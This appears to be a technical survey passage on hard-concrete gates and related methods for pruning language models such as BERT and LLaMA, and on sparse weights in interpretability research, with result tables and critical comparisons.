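Most users of a language model start with one pretrained on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own task. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the smallest weights usually stay the smallest, and magnitude pruning removes nearly the same weights whatever the task. Gates are trained on the task's loss, so they might have a larger advantage over magnitude pruning here than in networks trained from scratch.

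### Per-weight gates on BERT

In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) used hard-concrete gates as a baseline for their own pruning method. They fine-tuned and pruned BERT-base with one gate per weight and a fixed penalty coefficient. They froze the embeddings, and the remaining layers had about 84 million weights.

The experiments covered three tasks. In SQuAD, the model searches a passage for the answer to a question. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. On each task, every method trained for the same number of steps. Magnitude pruning was gradual.

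The SQuAD scores below are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of the overlap with the correct answer, and the others are accuracies in per cent:

| Task (unpruned score) | Weights kept | Magnitude pruning | Hard-concrete gates | Movement pruning | Soft movement pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (88.1) | 10% | 78.5 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| SQuAD (88.1) | 3% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| MNLI (84.5) | 10% | 77.8 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
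| MNLI (84.5) | 3% | 68.9 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| QQP (91.4) | 10% | 78.8 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| QQP (91.4) | 3% | 72.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 89.3 |

With 3% of the weights left, models pruned with the gates scored between 6 and 19 points higher than those pruned by magnitude. At 10%, the lead was smaller and less consistent. The two methods tied on MNLI, and magnitude pruning was half a point ahead on a second MNLI test set. When more than 70% of the weights remained, magnitude pruning did better than every other method.

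This is nearly the reverse of the translation experiment by Gale and colleagues, in which gates led at densities of 30% and above and fell behind between 20% and 5%. Both experiments used gradual magnitude pruning as the baseline, so a weak baseline can't explain the difference. Pretraining is a more likely reason. In a network trained from scratch, the size of a weight reflects the task's data, whereas in a fine-tuned network it mostly reflects the earlier training. Choosing weights by size then does the most harm when few can be kept.

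Sanh and colleagues also trained the pruned models to imitate the outputs of an unpruned model, a technique called distillation. In models that kept 3% of their weights, distillation raised the SQuAD score from 73.3 to 75.8 for gates and from 54.5 to 59.6 for magnitude pruning. The ranking of the methods stayed almost the same.

### Movement scores and gate locations

Movement pruning also gives every weight a trainable score. At each step, the basic version keeps the weights with the highest scores, up to a share set by the user, and leaves the rest out of the forward pass. Training then updates the scores with straight-through slopes, as if the selection step were not there. In the notation used for gates, each step changes a score in proportion to

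$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_j}\,\tilde\theta_j.$$

This product is positive when training pushes the weight away from zero. Suppose one weight is 0.02 and the loss falls by 0.5 per unit increase in it. The product is +0.01, so the weight's score rises. Suppose a second weight is 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.5 per unit increase in it. The product is −0.25, so that weight's score falls. If both trends continue, movement pruning will keep the first weight and remove the second. Magnitude pruning would do the opposite as long as the second weight is larger.

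The data loss moves a gate's location by the same product multiplied by $\frac{\zeta-\gamma}{\beta}s_j(1-s_j)$, or by zero if the sampled gate is exactly 0 or 1. Sanh and colleagues therefore count L0 gates as another movement-based method. In movement pruning, however, a removed weight's score still gets a gradient at every step, so the weight can return when it becomes useful. A gate at exactly 0 gets no gradient from the data loss. Movement pruning also selects weights only by the order of their scores, so the user gets exactly the requested density without a penalty or a multiplier.

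Soft movement pruning is closer to L0 gating. It keeps every weight whose score exceeds a fixed threshold and uses a penalty to lower the scores, so the user again has to tune the penalty coefficient. It scored 1.5 to 6.6 points higher than the gates in the six comparisons. Since both methods use a penalty and let the density differ between layers, the advantage probably comes from the straight-through gradients, the absence of noise, or both. No experiment in the paper separates these two explanations. The gates were also trained without a density constraint.

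### Gates on changes to the weights

When Guo and colleagues put per-weight gates on BERT-large, they wanted to store many fine-tuned versions of one model cheaply. They keep each pretrained weight $\theta_j^{\text{pre}}$ fixed and learn a gated change to it:

$$\theta_j = \theta_j^{\text{pre}} + z_j w_j.$$

A closed gate leaves the weight at its pretrained value instead of setting it to zero. The finished model is as dense and slow as before, but each new task requires storing only the nonzero changes.

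The gates have a temperature of 1 and a stretch interval from −1.5 to 1.5, so $\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$ is zero and a gate is open with probability $\sigma(\log\alpha)$. The locations $\log\alpha$ start at 5, which opens 99.3% of the gates. All the changes $w_j$ start at zero, so training begins exactly from the pretrained model. The gradient of the data loss with respect to a location contains $w_j$ as a factor, so only the penalty moves the gates in the first step. The penalty coefficient is 0.000000125, which adds about 42 to the loss at the start because there are 340 million gates.

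After three epochs, Guo and colleagues sample each gate once more and keep that value, instead of setting it with a formula. The share of weights that still have a nonzero change then depends on the task. In one version of the method, it ranged from 0.6% to 3.3% and averaged 1.4%.

They wanted to change exactly 0.5% of the weights for every task, and found it more efficient to cut the remaining changes by size than to search for a coefficient. They considered the Lagrangian constraint of Wang, Wohlwend and Lei, but objected that it only pushes the model towards the target and makes an exact density hard to reach. They therefore kept only the largest changes, up to the 0.5% limit, and trained those for another three to five epochs, holding the rest at zero.

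The cut lowered the average validation score on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, only from 84.9 to 84.8. Skipping the final training had a much larger effect, lowering the uncut version's score to 81.4. Going from 1.4% to 0.5% still removes nearly two thirds of the changes that the gates had kept, so the final pattern depends on both the learned gates and magnitude.

These are the GLUE test results, averaged over eight scores:

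| Method | Numbers stored per task, as a share of the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 80.6 |
| Largest changes after ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5% | 75.5 |
| Per-weight gates | 0.5% | 79.4 |
| Per-weight gates and group gates | 0.5% | 80.6 |
| Adapters (small trainable modules added between layers) | 3.6% | 80.4 |

The second and third rows compare learned gates with magnitude pruning unusually directly, because both methods end with the same cut and further training. The gates scored 3.9 points higher. However, the magnitude version went from 100% to 0.5% in a single step, and a gradual cut might have narrowed the gap.

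The fourth row adds a shared gate for each of the model's 393 weight matrices and bias vectors. A change to a weight takes effect only if both its own gate and the shared gate are open. This left 28% of the matrices and vectors unchanged, compared with 6% when each weight had only its own gate. It also raised the average to that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the method's best-known result comes from using per-weight and shared gates together.

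On SQuAD, changing 1% of the weights gave an F1 score of 92.1 with per-weight gates alone and 93.2 with group gates, compared with 90.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues suggest that limiting the changes also reduces overfitting. When only 0.5% of the 340 million weights change, a task's file shrinks from 1,297 MB to 13.6 MB, because each of the 1.7 million changes is stored as a 4-byte value and a 4-byte position.

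### Why later work gated whole structures

Neither of these methods made BERT noticeably faster. When Sanh and colleagues ran their pruned models with ordinary software, the scattered zeros hardly improved the speed. In *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019) found that neither PyTorch's sparse-matrix routine nor a specialised compiler sped up networks from which magnitude pruning had removed single weights. Shared gates avoid the problem by leaving smaller, ordinary matrices.

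Wang, Wohlwend and Lei replaced the fixed penalty with an augmented Lagrangian because, with the same coefficient, slightly different learning rates or pruning schedules led to models of very different sizes. *NASH* (2023) gives the same reason and uses the same kind of constraint to prune the encoders of encoder-decoder models.

Their gates control parts of a factorised matrix. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

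$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} z_k\,p_k q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is a column of numbers, $q_k$ is a row, and their product is a full matrix of rank one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while each piece needs only 8,192 numbers. Starting with 2,048 pieces therefore keeps the original parameter count and needs 2,048 gates. Closing a gate removes a column and a row but can leave every input and output neuron in place, so it restricts the network less than removing neurons does.

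The main test used a recurrent language model with 100 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 24.5.

| Approximate share of weights kept | Gates on neurons | Gates on rank-one pieces | Magnitude pruning of rank-one pieces | Magnitude pruning of single weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
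| 50% | 26.7 | 25.3 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| 20% | 39.1 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 32.6 |

The choice of what to gate mattered more than the choice between gates and magnitude pruning. Gating rank-one pieces instead of neurons lowered perplexity by 1.4 to 7.2. Using gates instead of magnitude on the same pieces lowered perplexity by at most 0.4, and at 20% raised it by 0.6. The gates had a clearer advantage in a character-level Transformer. With 10% of the weights left, its loss was 1.17 bits per character with gates and 1.25 with magnitude pruning of the same pieces. None of these experiments used gates on individual weights.

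Wang, Wohlwend and Lei pruned the pretrained model RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, from 125 million weights to 80 million, which lowered its average score on four tasks from 90.8 to 89.5. They left its large embeddings unpruned, which limited how many weights they could remove.

They also avoided the gap between expected and realised density by sorting the gates after training by their probability of being open and keeping only as many as the target size allowed. With 80% to 90% of the weights removed, the pruned models ran 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast on ordinary processors. Training ran up to 2.4 times as fast, because all the examples in a batch use the same draw of the gates and the program can skip the closed pieces. With one gate per weight, the closed gates would be too scattered to skip in this way.

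### Gates at several levels

Later methods mostly kept the hard-concrete gate and the Lagrangian but changed what the gates control. The survey *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the choice of what to gate as the main difference between L0 methods for medium-sized language models.

CoFi, from *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022), has gates for whole attention and feed-forward layers, for attention heads, for feed-forward neurons and for the dimensions of the vectors that pass between layers. All the layers share the gates on these dimensions. A weight in an attention head is kept only if the gates for its layer, its head and its dimension are all open. If each gate were open independently with probability 0.8, the weight would be kept about 51% of the time.

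CoFi removes relatively few dimensions, but *Transfer Learning for Structured Pruning under Limited Task Data* (2023) reports that the gates on dimensions are still important for good compressed models. CoFi distills the unpruned model into the pruned one layer by layer. *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* reports speedups of more than 10 times and results competitive with those of small models trained by distillation alone. CoFi prunes a model for one task at a time.

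*Sheared LLaMA* (2023) applied this approach to general-purpose LLaMA models. It prunes towards a target chosen in advance and then continues pretraining. The paper reports that the resulting models outperform other language models of the same size. Huang and colleagues put the training at about 50 billion tokens. The final scores also reflect this much further training, so they can't be used to judge the gates' choices alone.

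*Compresso* (2023) reduces the computing resources needed for pruning by freezing the original weights. It trains the gates together with LoRA modules, pairs of narrow matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. These modules let the remaining parts of the model adjust to the pruning.

### The case against random gates

Huang and colleagues question whether large language models should use random gates. They object that the gates are random in training but fixed afterwards, that the noise slows convergence, and that a hard-concrete gate can't exceed 1. If pruning removes half the heads in an attention layer, the remaining ones may need to contribute more than before, and with frozen weights, only the gates could provide the increase.

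Their replacement, Deterministic Differentiable Pruning, gives each attention head or feed-forward channel a trainable number $a$ and uses $\max(0, a)$ as its gate. The gate can therefore be exactly 0 or any positive number. A separate score measures how much the component counts towards the density:

$$s = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0,\ 1.2\,\sigma\!\left(2.4\,\frac{a-\mu}{\mu}\right)-0.1\right)\right).$$

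This is the stretch and clip of the hard-concrete gate without the random draw. The score is 0 when $a$ is 0 and reaches 1 when $a$ is $2\mu$. During training, $\mu$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so a component with $a = 0.3$ counts as 0.23 of a component at the start and a whole one at the end.

An augmented Lagrangian holds the average score at the target. A further penalty on $s(1-s)$ pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. The method uses straight-through gradient estimates for the clipping, so a closed component can still receive a gradient.

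Huang and colleagues prove that the method meets the budget exactly as $\mu$ approaches zero, provided that every $a$ stays a fixed distance from the point where its gate closes. They don't show that training always satisfies this condition. In their experiments, the density was within one percentage point of the target.

The experiment starts with random hard-concrete gates and adds the changes one at a time to measure what each contributes. Every pruned model in this table is missing 20% of its prunable units, and the scores are average accuracies on a set of language tasks. DeepSeekMoE-16B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts.

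| Version | LLaMA-7B | DeepSeekMoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 65.96 | 62.28 |
| Random hard-concrete gates | 59.95 | 61.58 |
| Noise removed, penalty on middling scores added | 61.74 | 61.65 |
| Gates allowed above 1 | 63.92 | 61.80 |
| Distillation added | 64.13 | 61.84 |

On LLaMA-7B, removing the noise and adding the new penalty in the same step gained 1.8 points, so we can't tell how much came from each. Letting gates exceed 1 gained slightly more, 2.2 points. On the mixture-of-experts model, all the changes together gained only about a quarter of a point.

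The limit at 1 should matter much less when the weights can train, because a weight can grow to make up for a bounded gate. The 2.2 points therefore probably don't carry over to the ordinary method, which trains weights and gates together. The objection to noise could still apply there, and it might be more serious with one gate per weight, because each gate has a weaker signal relative to the noise. However, these experiments used only shared gates.

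For their main comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the gates on 30 million tokens, which took about 20 minutes for LLaMA-7B on four processors. The baselines for LLaMA selected components with fixed formulas and then fine-tuned the pruned models on a similar number of tokens. With half the units removed, LLaMA-7B had an average accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 53.2% for the best baseline. For LLaMA-13B, the figures were 62.1% and 58.2%. Huang and colleagues claim a gain of more than 7 points on LLaMA-13B, but this is true only against the weaker of their two baselines.

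Pruning lowered the scores of larger models less. At 20% pruning, Qwen3-32B fell from 72.1% to 71.1% and Qwen3-4B from 65.4% to 63.0%. At 50%, they scored 66.5% and 47.6%. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new method scored 70.0% at 20% pruning, against 69.9% for the best baseline. At 60%, it scored 63.4% against 59.0%, though the baselines in this comparison had no training after pruning.

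The speedup depended on the hardware. LLaMA-7B ran 1.36 times as fast with 20% of its units removed and 2.20 times as fast with 50% removed. Qwen3-30B-A3B ran only 1.11 times as fast with 20% of its expert channels removed.

### Meeting the budget at every step

A Lagrange multiplier lets the density exceed the target for part of training. In *GRASPrune*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead apply a mask that meets the budget at every step. They argue that gate scores should be learned under the same budget that applies to the final selection.

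Their method prunes feed-forward channels and groups of attention heads from a model with frozen weights. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a probability for each unit from its trainable score.
2. Sort all the units in the model by probability.
3. Keep units from the top of the list until the next one would exceed the parameter budget.
4. Run the model with the kept units at 1 and the others at 0.
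5. Update every score with a straight-through slope, including the scores of the removed units.

Each unit is assigned a size based on its parameter count. In LLaMA-2-7B, one attention head has about as many parameters as 171 feed-forward channels. Wang, Xiao and colleagues use this size only to check the budget. When they ranked units by probability divided by size, the selection shifted towards smaller units and the pruned model got worse. After fixing the mask, they learn a scale for each surviving unit and fold it into the weights. Unlike a hard-concrete gate, the scale can exceed 1.

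Movement pruning had already used this strategy on individual weights. It selected a set number of them at every step and passed gradients to the removed ones, although its schedule lowered the number gradually. With shared gates, the sorting takes about 0.1% of the gate training time on LLaMA-2-7B, but with one gate per weight, it would have to rank billions of numbers.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared their method with three others that need little or no training. FLAP was usually the strongest of these:

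| Parameters kept in LLaMA-2-7B | WikiText-2 perplexity, new method | WikiText-2 perplexity, FLAP | C4 perplexity, new method | C4 perplexity, FLAP | Average accuracy, new method | Average accuracy, FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.47 | 7.12 | 11.44 | 10.71 | 61.4% | 60.5% |
| 60% | 9.64 | 13.86 | 18.87 | 20.20 | 50.3% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 12.18 | 24.80 | 27.89 | 36.58 | 46.5% | 44.5% |
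| 40% | 16.65 | 51.69 | 43.19 | 95.45 | 40.6% | 39.6% |

The WikiText-2 perplexity probably makes the method look better than it is, because the gates were trained on text from the same collection. On C4, a collection of web pages, FLAP had the lower perplexity at 80% of the parameters, and the new method's lead at 60% was much smaller. The two methods' accuracies differ by only one or two points throughout. At 50%, the new method's accuracy was 22 points below the unpruned model's 69.0%, so neither pruned model would be a good substitute for the original.

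These figures are little evidence of whether a hard budget is better than a Lagrangian, because none of the three baselines used learned hard-concrete gates. Wang, Xiao and colleagues say that random gates may be unstable under strict budgets and don't account for differences in resource use. The second criticism doesn't apply to every version, since Wang, Wohlwend and Lei weight each gate by the size of its group. The results also can't be compared with those of Huang and colleagues, who report a perplexity of 12.18 for the unpruned LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2, while Wang, Xiao and colleagues report 5.49, so the two groups must have measured it differently.

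### Removing single weights from models with billions of weights

The usual way to prune individual weights in very large models is one-shot pruning, which scores each weight with a fixed formula and removes the lowest-scoring ones without learning a mask. One common formula multiplies a weight's absolute value by the typical size of its input, so a small weight on a large input can survive. *Compresso* points out that such methods typically remove the same share of weights from every layer. They are attractive mainly because they take far less computation than learning a gate for every weight.

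Most learned masks at this scale use the 2:4 pattern, which keeps exactly two of every four neighbouring weights. Recent graphics processors can multiply such matrices faster than dense ones. The pattern also fixes the density at 50%, so training needs no penalty or Lagrange multiplier to control it.

Independent gates are a poor fit for 2:4 sparsity, which keeps exactly two of every four weights. If four gates are each open with probability 0.5, exactly two are open only 37.5% of the time. MaskLLM instead learns which of the six possible pairs to keep in each group of four. Huang and colleagues describe it as a modified hard-concrete relaxation, but it ties the gates in each group together, so it doesn't show how independent gates would train. MaskLLM needs far more memory than MaskPro, which learns 2:4 masks without backpropagation.

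Other methods train the weights along with the 2:4 mask. Huang and colleagues write that two of these, AST and CAST, produced 2:4 versions of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models without loss of quality. They give no figures for this claim, and some of the same researchers developed both methods. If the claim is correct, letting the remaining weights adjust may matter as much as choosing which ones to keep.

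Mozaffari and colleagues came closest to using per-weight hard-concrete gates in a model with billions of weights, but their gates had no stretch or clipping. Guo and colleagues used true hard-concrete gates on individual weights, but their model had 340 million weights, and the gates removed changes to the weights rather than the weights themselves. Neither experiment shows whether per-weight hard-concrete gates can prune a model with billions of weights.

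## Per-weight gates in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers use sparse weights in two ways. Some freeze a trained model and train gates to find a subnetwork, a subset of the model's weights that can do one task without the rest. Others train a new model with so few nonzero weights that a person can trace its connections. Researchers have mostly used hard-concrete gates for the first purpose, while the main work on the second uses magnitude pruning.

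### Searching a frozen model

To test whether a language model encodes a property such as part of speech, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. High accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe, rather than the model, may have learned the task. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tried to reduce this risk by removing parts of the model instead of adding new ones.

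They froze the weights of BERT-base and trained hard-concrete gates on them, together with an output head that turns the model's final vectors into labels. The penalty coefficient, which multiplies the expected density, stayed at 0 for the first quarter of training, rose steadily to its maximum (1 in the main experiments) over the next half, and then stayed there. The gates' learning rate was 0.2, 4,000 times the head's. They set no density constraint, but a probe doesn't have to reach any particular density.

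Cao and colleagues measure a probe's complexity by the number of bits needed to store what it learned. Each gate takes one bit, for open or closed. The one-bit count assumes that the finished gates are all 0 or 1, since a fractional gate would also rescale its weight. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same kind of mask and rounds each gate with a threshold before running the model.

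The rival probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer. Its parameters are real numbers, so Cao and colleagues plotted it at both 1 bit and 32 bits per parameter. They varied the complexity of the gated probe by changing how many weights share a gate, and that of the MLP by limiting the rank of its hidden layer:

| Probe | Learned numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One gate per weight matrix | 72 | 72 |
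| One gate per neuron | 55,296 | 55,296 |
| One gate per weight | 42.5 million | 42.5 million |
| MLP, rank 1 | 1,536 | 1,536 to 49,152 |
| MLP, full rank | 1.18 million | 1.18 million to 37.7 million |

The gate totals come from their count of 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights. Sanh and colleagues pruned about 84 million weights in the same model, so the true per-weight total may be twice as large. The totals exclude the output head, which both probes train.

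The gated probe was more accurate than the MLP at every level of complexity. For part-of-speech tagging and parsing, it did well with only 72 gates, whereas the MLP had already lost much of its accuracy at about 20,000 bits.

### Whether a mask reveals an ability or creates one

Choosing which weights to remove can also train a network to do a new task. Mallya and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to other tasks by learning only a mask. Cao and colleagues cite this result as their reason for also running their probes on models with random weights as a control. In one version they reset the encoder (all the layers above the word embeddings), and in the other they reset the embeddings too. A good probe should score high on the pretrained model and low on the reset ones.

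These results used one gate per neuron. The scores are accuracy for tagging, the share of correctly labelled grammatical links for parsing, and F1 for recognising names:

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Gates | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Tagging | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Tagging | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Gates | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
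| Parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Names | Gates | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Names | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the gated probe is better than the MLP probe at finding abilities and worse at learning them. The first claim holds for all three tasks, but the second holds clearly only for names. On tagging, the gates scored slightly higher than the MLP on both reset models. Still, the gap between the pretrained model and the model with a reset encoder was wider with gates on every task. For parsing, it was 33 points with gates and 23 with the MLP.

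The location of the surviving weights also suggests that the masks found real structure in the pretrained model. In that model, the weights for tagging were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were higher, and those for names were higher still, which matches earlier results from ordinary probes. In the model with a reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

This evidence is weaker for per-weight gates, because the reported controls all used neuron gates. A mask with 42.5 million gates could store far more than the task requires. Random yes-or-no labels for all 12,541 sentences in the tagging and parsing data would take only 12,541 bits. A mask with 72 gates can't store that much, so its high accuracy is better evidence that BERT already had most of the ability. Finer gates can show more precisely where an ability is, but they make it harder to rule out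 that the mask created it. This trade-off is an inference from the bit counts, not a measured result.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows that even masks with few open gates can create new behaviour. Drori trained small sparse language models on simple stories, froze them, and learned which nodes to keep. Each gate covered a whole node (a neuron or a channel) instead of a single weight, and used a step function instead of the hard-concrete distribution. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The pruned model got more than 95% of these right with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

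Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. For example, one node classified sentences as questions in the pruned model but not in the original. In another task, the original model was right 81% of the time on a type of prompt that the mask's training data left out. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the pruned models from those 77 runs were almost always wrong on the left-out prompts, so they used a mechanism that the full model could not have been relying on.

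A mask on single weights can produce every subnetwork that a mask on nodes can, and many more, so it should be at least as easy to misuse. A researcher who trains a weight mask should repeat the search on a model with random weights, on a nonsense version of the task, and with several seeds. They should then test the subnetwork on prompts unlike those used to train the mask.

### Training a sparse model from the start

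Gao and colleagues object that masks on ordinary dense models leave circuits too large to interpret directly. A circuit here is the set of nodes, and the nonzero weights between them, that a model needs for one task. They therefore made the whole model sparse, using no gates on the weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every weight, including those at zero, and update all of them with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.
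2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the number of entries to keep, which falls linearly from all of them to the target over the first half of training.

For the largest and sparsest models, the decline took 80% of training instead of half. The rule applies to all weights, including embeddings and biases, and every matrix has the same density. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also set about three quarters of their activations to zero. A table of how often each token follows another stays dense, so the sparse weights don't have to learn those frequencies.

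A removed weight starts each step at zero, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues keep Adam's running averages for removed weights, so a consistent gradient can build up a larger update over several steps. They also set the constant in Adam's denominator to 0.1 instead of the usual $10^{-8}$. When gradients are well below 0.1, this makes each update roughly proportional to the average gradient. The removed weights that would help most should then be the most likely to return, though this is an inference from the formula.

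To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes to look for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss, holding every removed node at its average activation. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its training text equally well. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections at any given task loss.

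The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the second neuron's result to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely reduced the model's performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

Drori repeated the comparison on three language tasks. On two of them, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori presents the problems with masks as a flaw in the pruning method, not in sparse training, but recommends measuring circuit sizes again with a better method. Until someone does, the 16-fold figure depends on a procedure that can also find circuits the model doesn't use.

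Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They also report difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

### Explaining single weights

A small circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions that hold across all of a model's training text. They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs for each weight, each a guess at when the weight matters. One program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

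They scored each program by restoring the weight only at positions where the program returns true, then only where it returns false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the program returns true reduces that rise to 0.00004, those positions recover 90% of the effect. If restoring it where the program returns false reduces the rise to 0.00036, those positions recover 10%. A weight counts as interpretable if the true positions recover at least 75% of the effect and the false positions recover at most 25%. The program must also return true on no more than half of all positions, since a program that always returned true would recover everything.

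Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested weights from the MLP layers of four models. The last column requires a description to work reliably on ten samples of new text:

| Model | Share of weights at zero | Interpretable on the original text | Interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | About 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | About 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
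| Dense story model from Drori | None | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | None | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages in the last two columns cover only nonzero weights. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, up to 20–30% were interpretable in the sparse models, compared with 0–3% in the dense ones.

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training set. In the dense model, 1.5% of weights have a reliable description and 98.5% do not. In the sparse model, 98% of weights are zero and need no explanation, about 0.2% have a reliable description, and 1.8% remain unexplained. Most of the gain therefore comes from having fewer weights to explain, and the rest comes from the higher share of interpretable weights among the nonzero ones.

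Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rates vary by as much as 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the programs, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Both sparse models were made with the magnitude rule, so we can't tell from this study whether weights that survive hard-concrete gating are equally easy to describe.

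### Gates or the largest weights

Gao and colleagues got a slightly higher loss with hard-concrete gates than with their own rule. They also tried using the gates to extract circuits from trained models, but could not beat their own pruning method. They report only the loss of the models trained with gates, so those models might still have smaller circuits than models trained with their rule. The rest of this comparison is mostly inferred from how the two methods work.

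The magnitude rule fixes the number of nonzero weights, so Gao and colleagues could widen a model while holding that number constant. They found that wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits. The same experiment with gates would need a density constraint and a final sort by the gates' location parameters, because gated networks with a target density of 1% have ended at up to 2.6%.

Gates might divide the weights among layers better. Gao and colleagues give every matrix the same density, whereas gates with a single multiplier can keep more weights in the layers where they lower the loss most. It isn't known whether this would make circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues also keep at least four weights per neuron or attention channel to reduce the number of dead neurons. This raises the loss, and they are unsure whether to retain the rule. Gates have no such minimum unless the user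 adds one.

The extra memory for gates grows with the total number of weights, including those set to zero, so gates would limit how wide a model can be. This is a serious drawback if wider models are easier to interpret.

Random gates could also lead to larger circuits. Suppose a neuron needs four connections and each gate is open 90% of the time. All four are then open in only 66% of steps, so training may build backup connections that do the same job. The penalty on open gates discourages such duplicates, and the problem should fade as the gates settle. Still, noise probably harms a neuron with four connections more than it harms one with thousands. One could test whether random gates enlarge circuits by training models with and without random gates to the same loss and density, then comparing their circuits.

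Below 1% density, most gates would be nearly closed and would rarely receive a gradient from the data, while the magnitude rule computes a gradient for every weight at every step. However, the magnitude rule discards a weight's value each time it removes the weight, while a closed gate leaves the underlying weight intact. Gao and colleagues suspect that their rule doesn't explore different patterns of zeros as efficiently as it could. Still, they have used it to train working models at 0.1% density, and no published per-weight hard-concrete model has a comparable circuit analysis at that density.

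### Limiting the loss instead of the density

Researchers who want the simplest model of a given quality may prefer to fix the loss and let training find the density. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, do this for attention. In the notation used for gates, with $\ell$ as the highest acceptable loss, the problem is

$$\min\ d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L} \le \ell,$$

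and the Lagrangian is $d + \lambda(\mathcal{L}-\ell)$. The multiplier now applies to the loss. It grows while the loss is too high, which makes training concentrate on prediction, and shrinks once the loss is below the limit, which lets the sparsity term close more gates.

Draye and colleagues use gates on connections between tokens, not on weights. For each pair of tokens, an attention head computes the probability that information may pass, then samples a gate that is either 0 or 1. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of these connections stayed active when the loss was limited to 3.50 (the original loss was 3.48). In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed active with a limit of 2.29 (originally 2.25). They report that the circuits for individual tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

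The same constraint would work with per-weight gates in principle, but training estimates the loss from small batches, so dual restarts would be prone to the false restarts that Sohrabi and colleagues warn about. Averaging the loss over many batches would be safer.

*ConSA* (2026), another recent paper on sparse transformers, uses an augmented Lagrangian to reach a target sparsity in attention, but its hard-concrete gates are shared, so it doesn't gate single weights either. It relies on the gates settling near 0 or 1, then removes the noise and rounds them.

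*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix of a pretrained model as the product of two sparse matrices with a fixed total number of nonzero entries, instead of training a new sparse model. The solver alternates between fitting the two matrices and removing entries from each to meet its limit, so it needs no gates or penalty. On single matrices, the method matched the accuracy of trained replacements using less than 1% as much data. Yan and colleagues had to fine-tune the nonzero entries when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, because the errors added up across layers.
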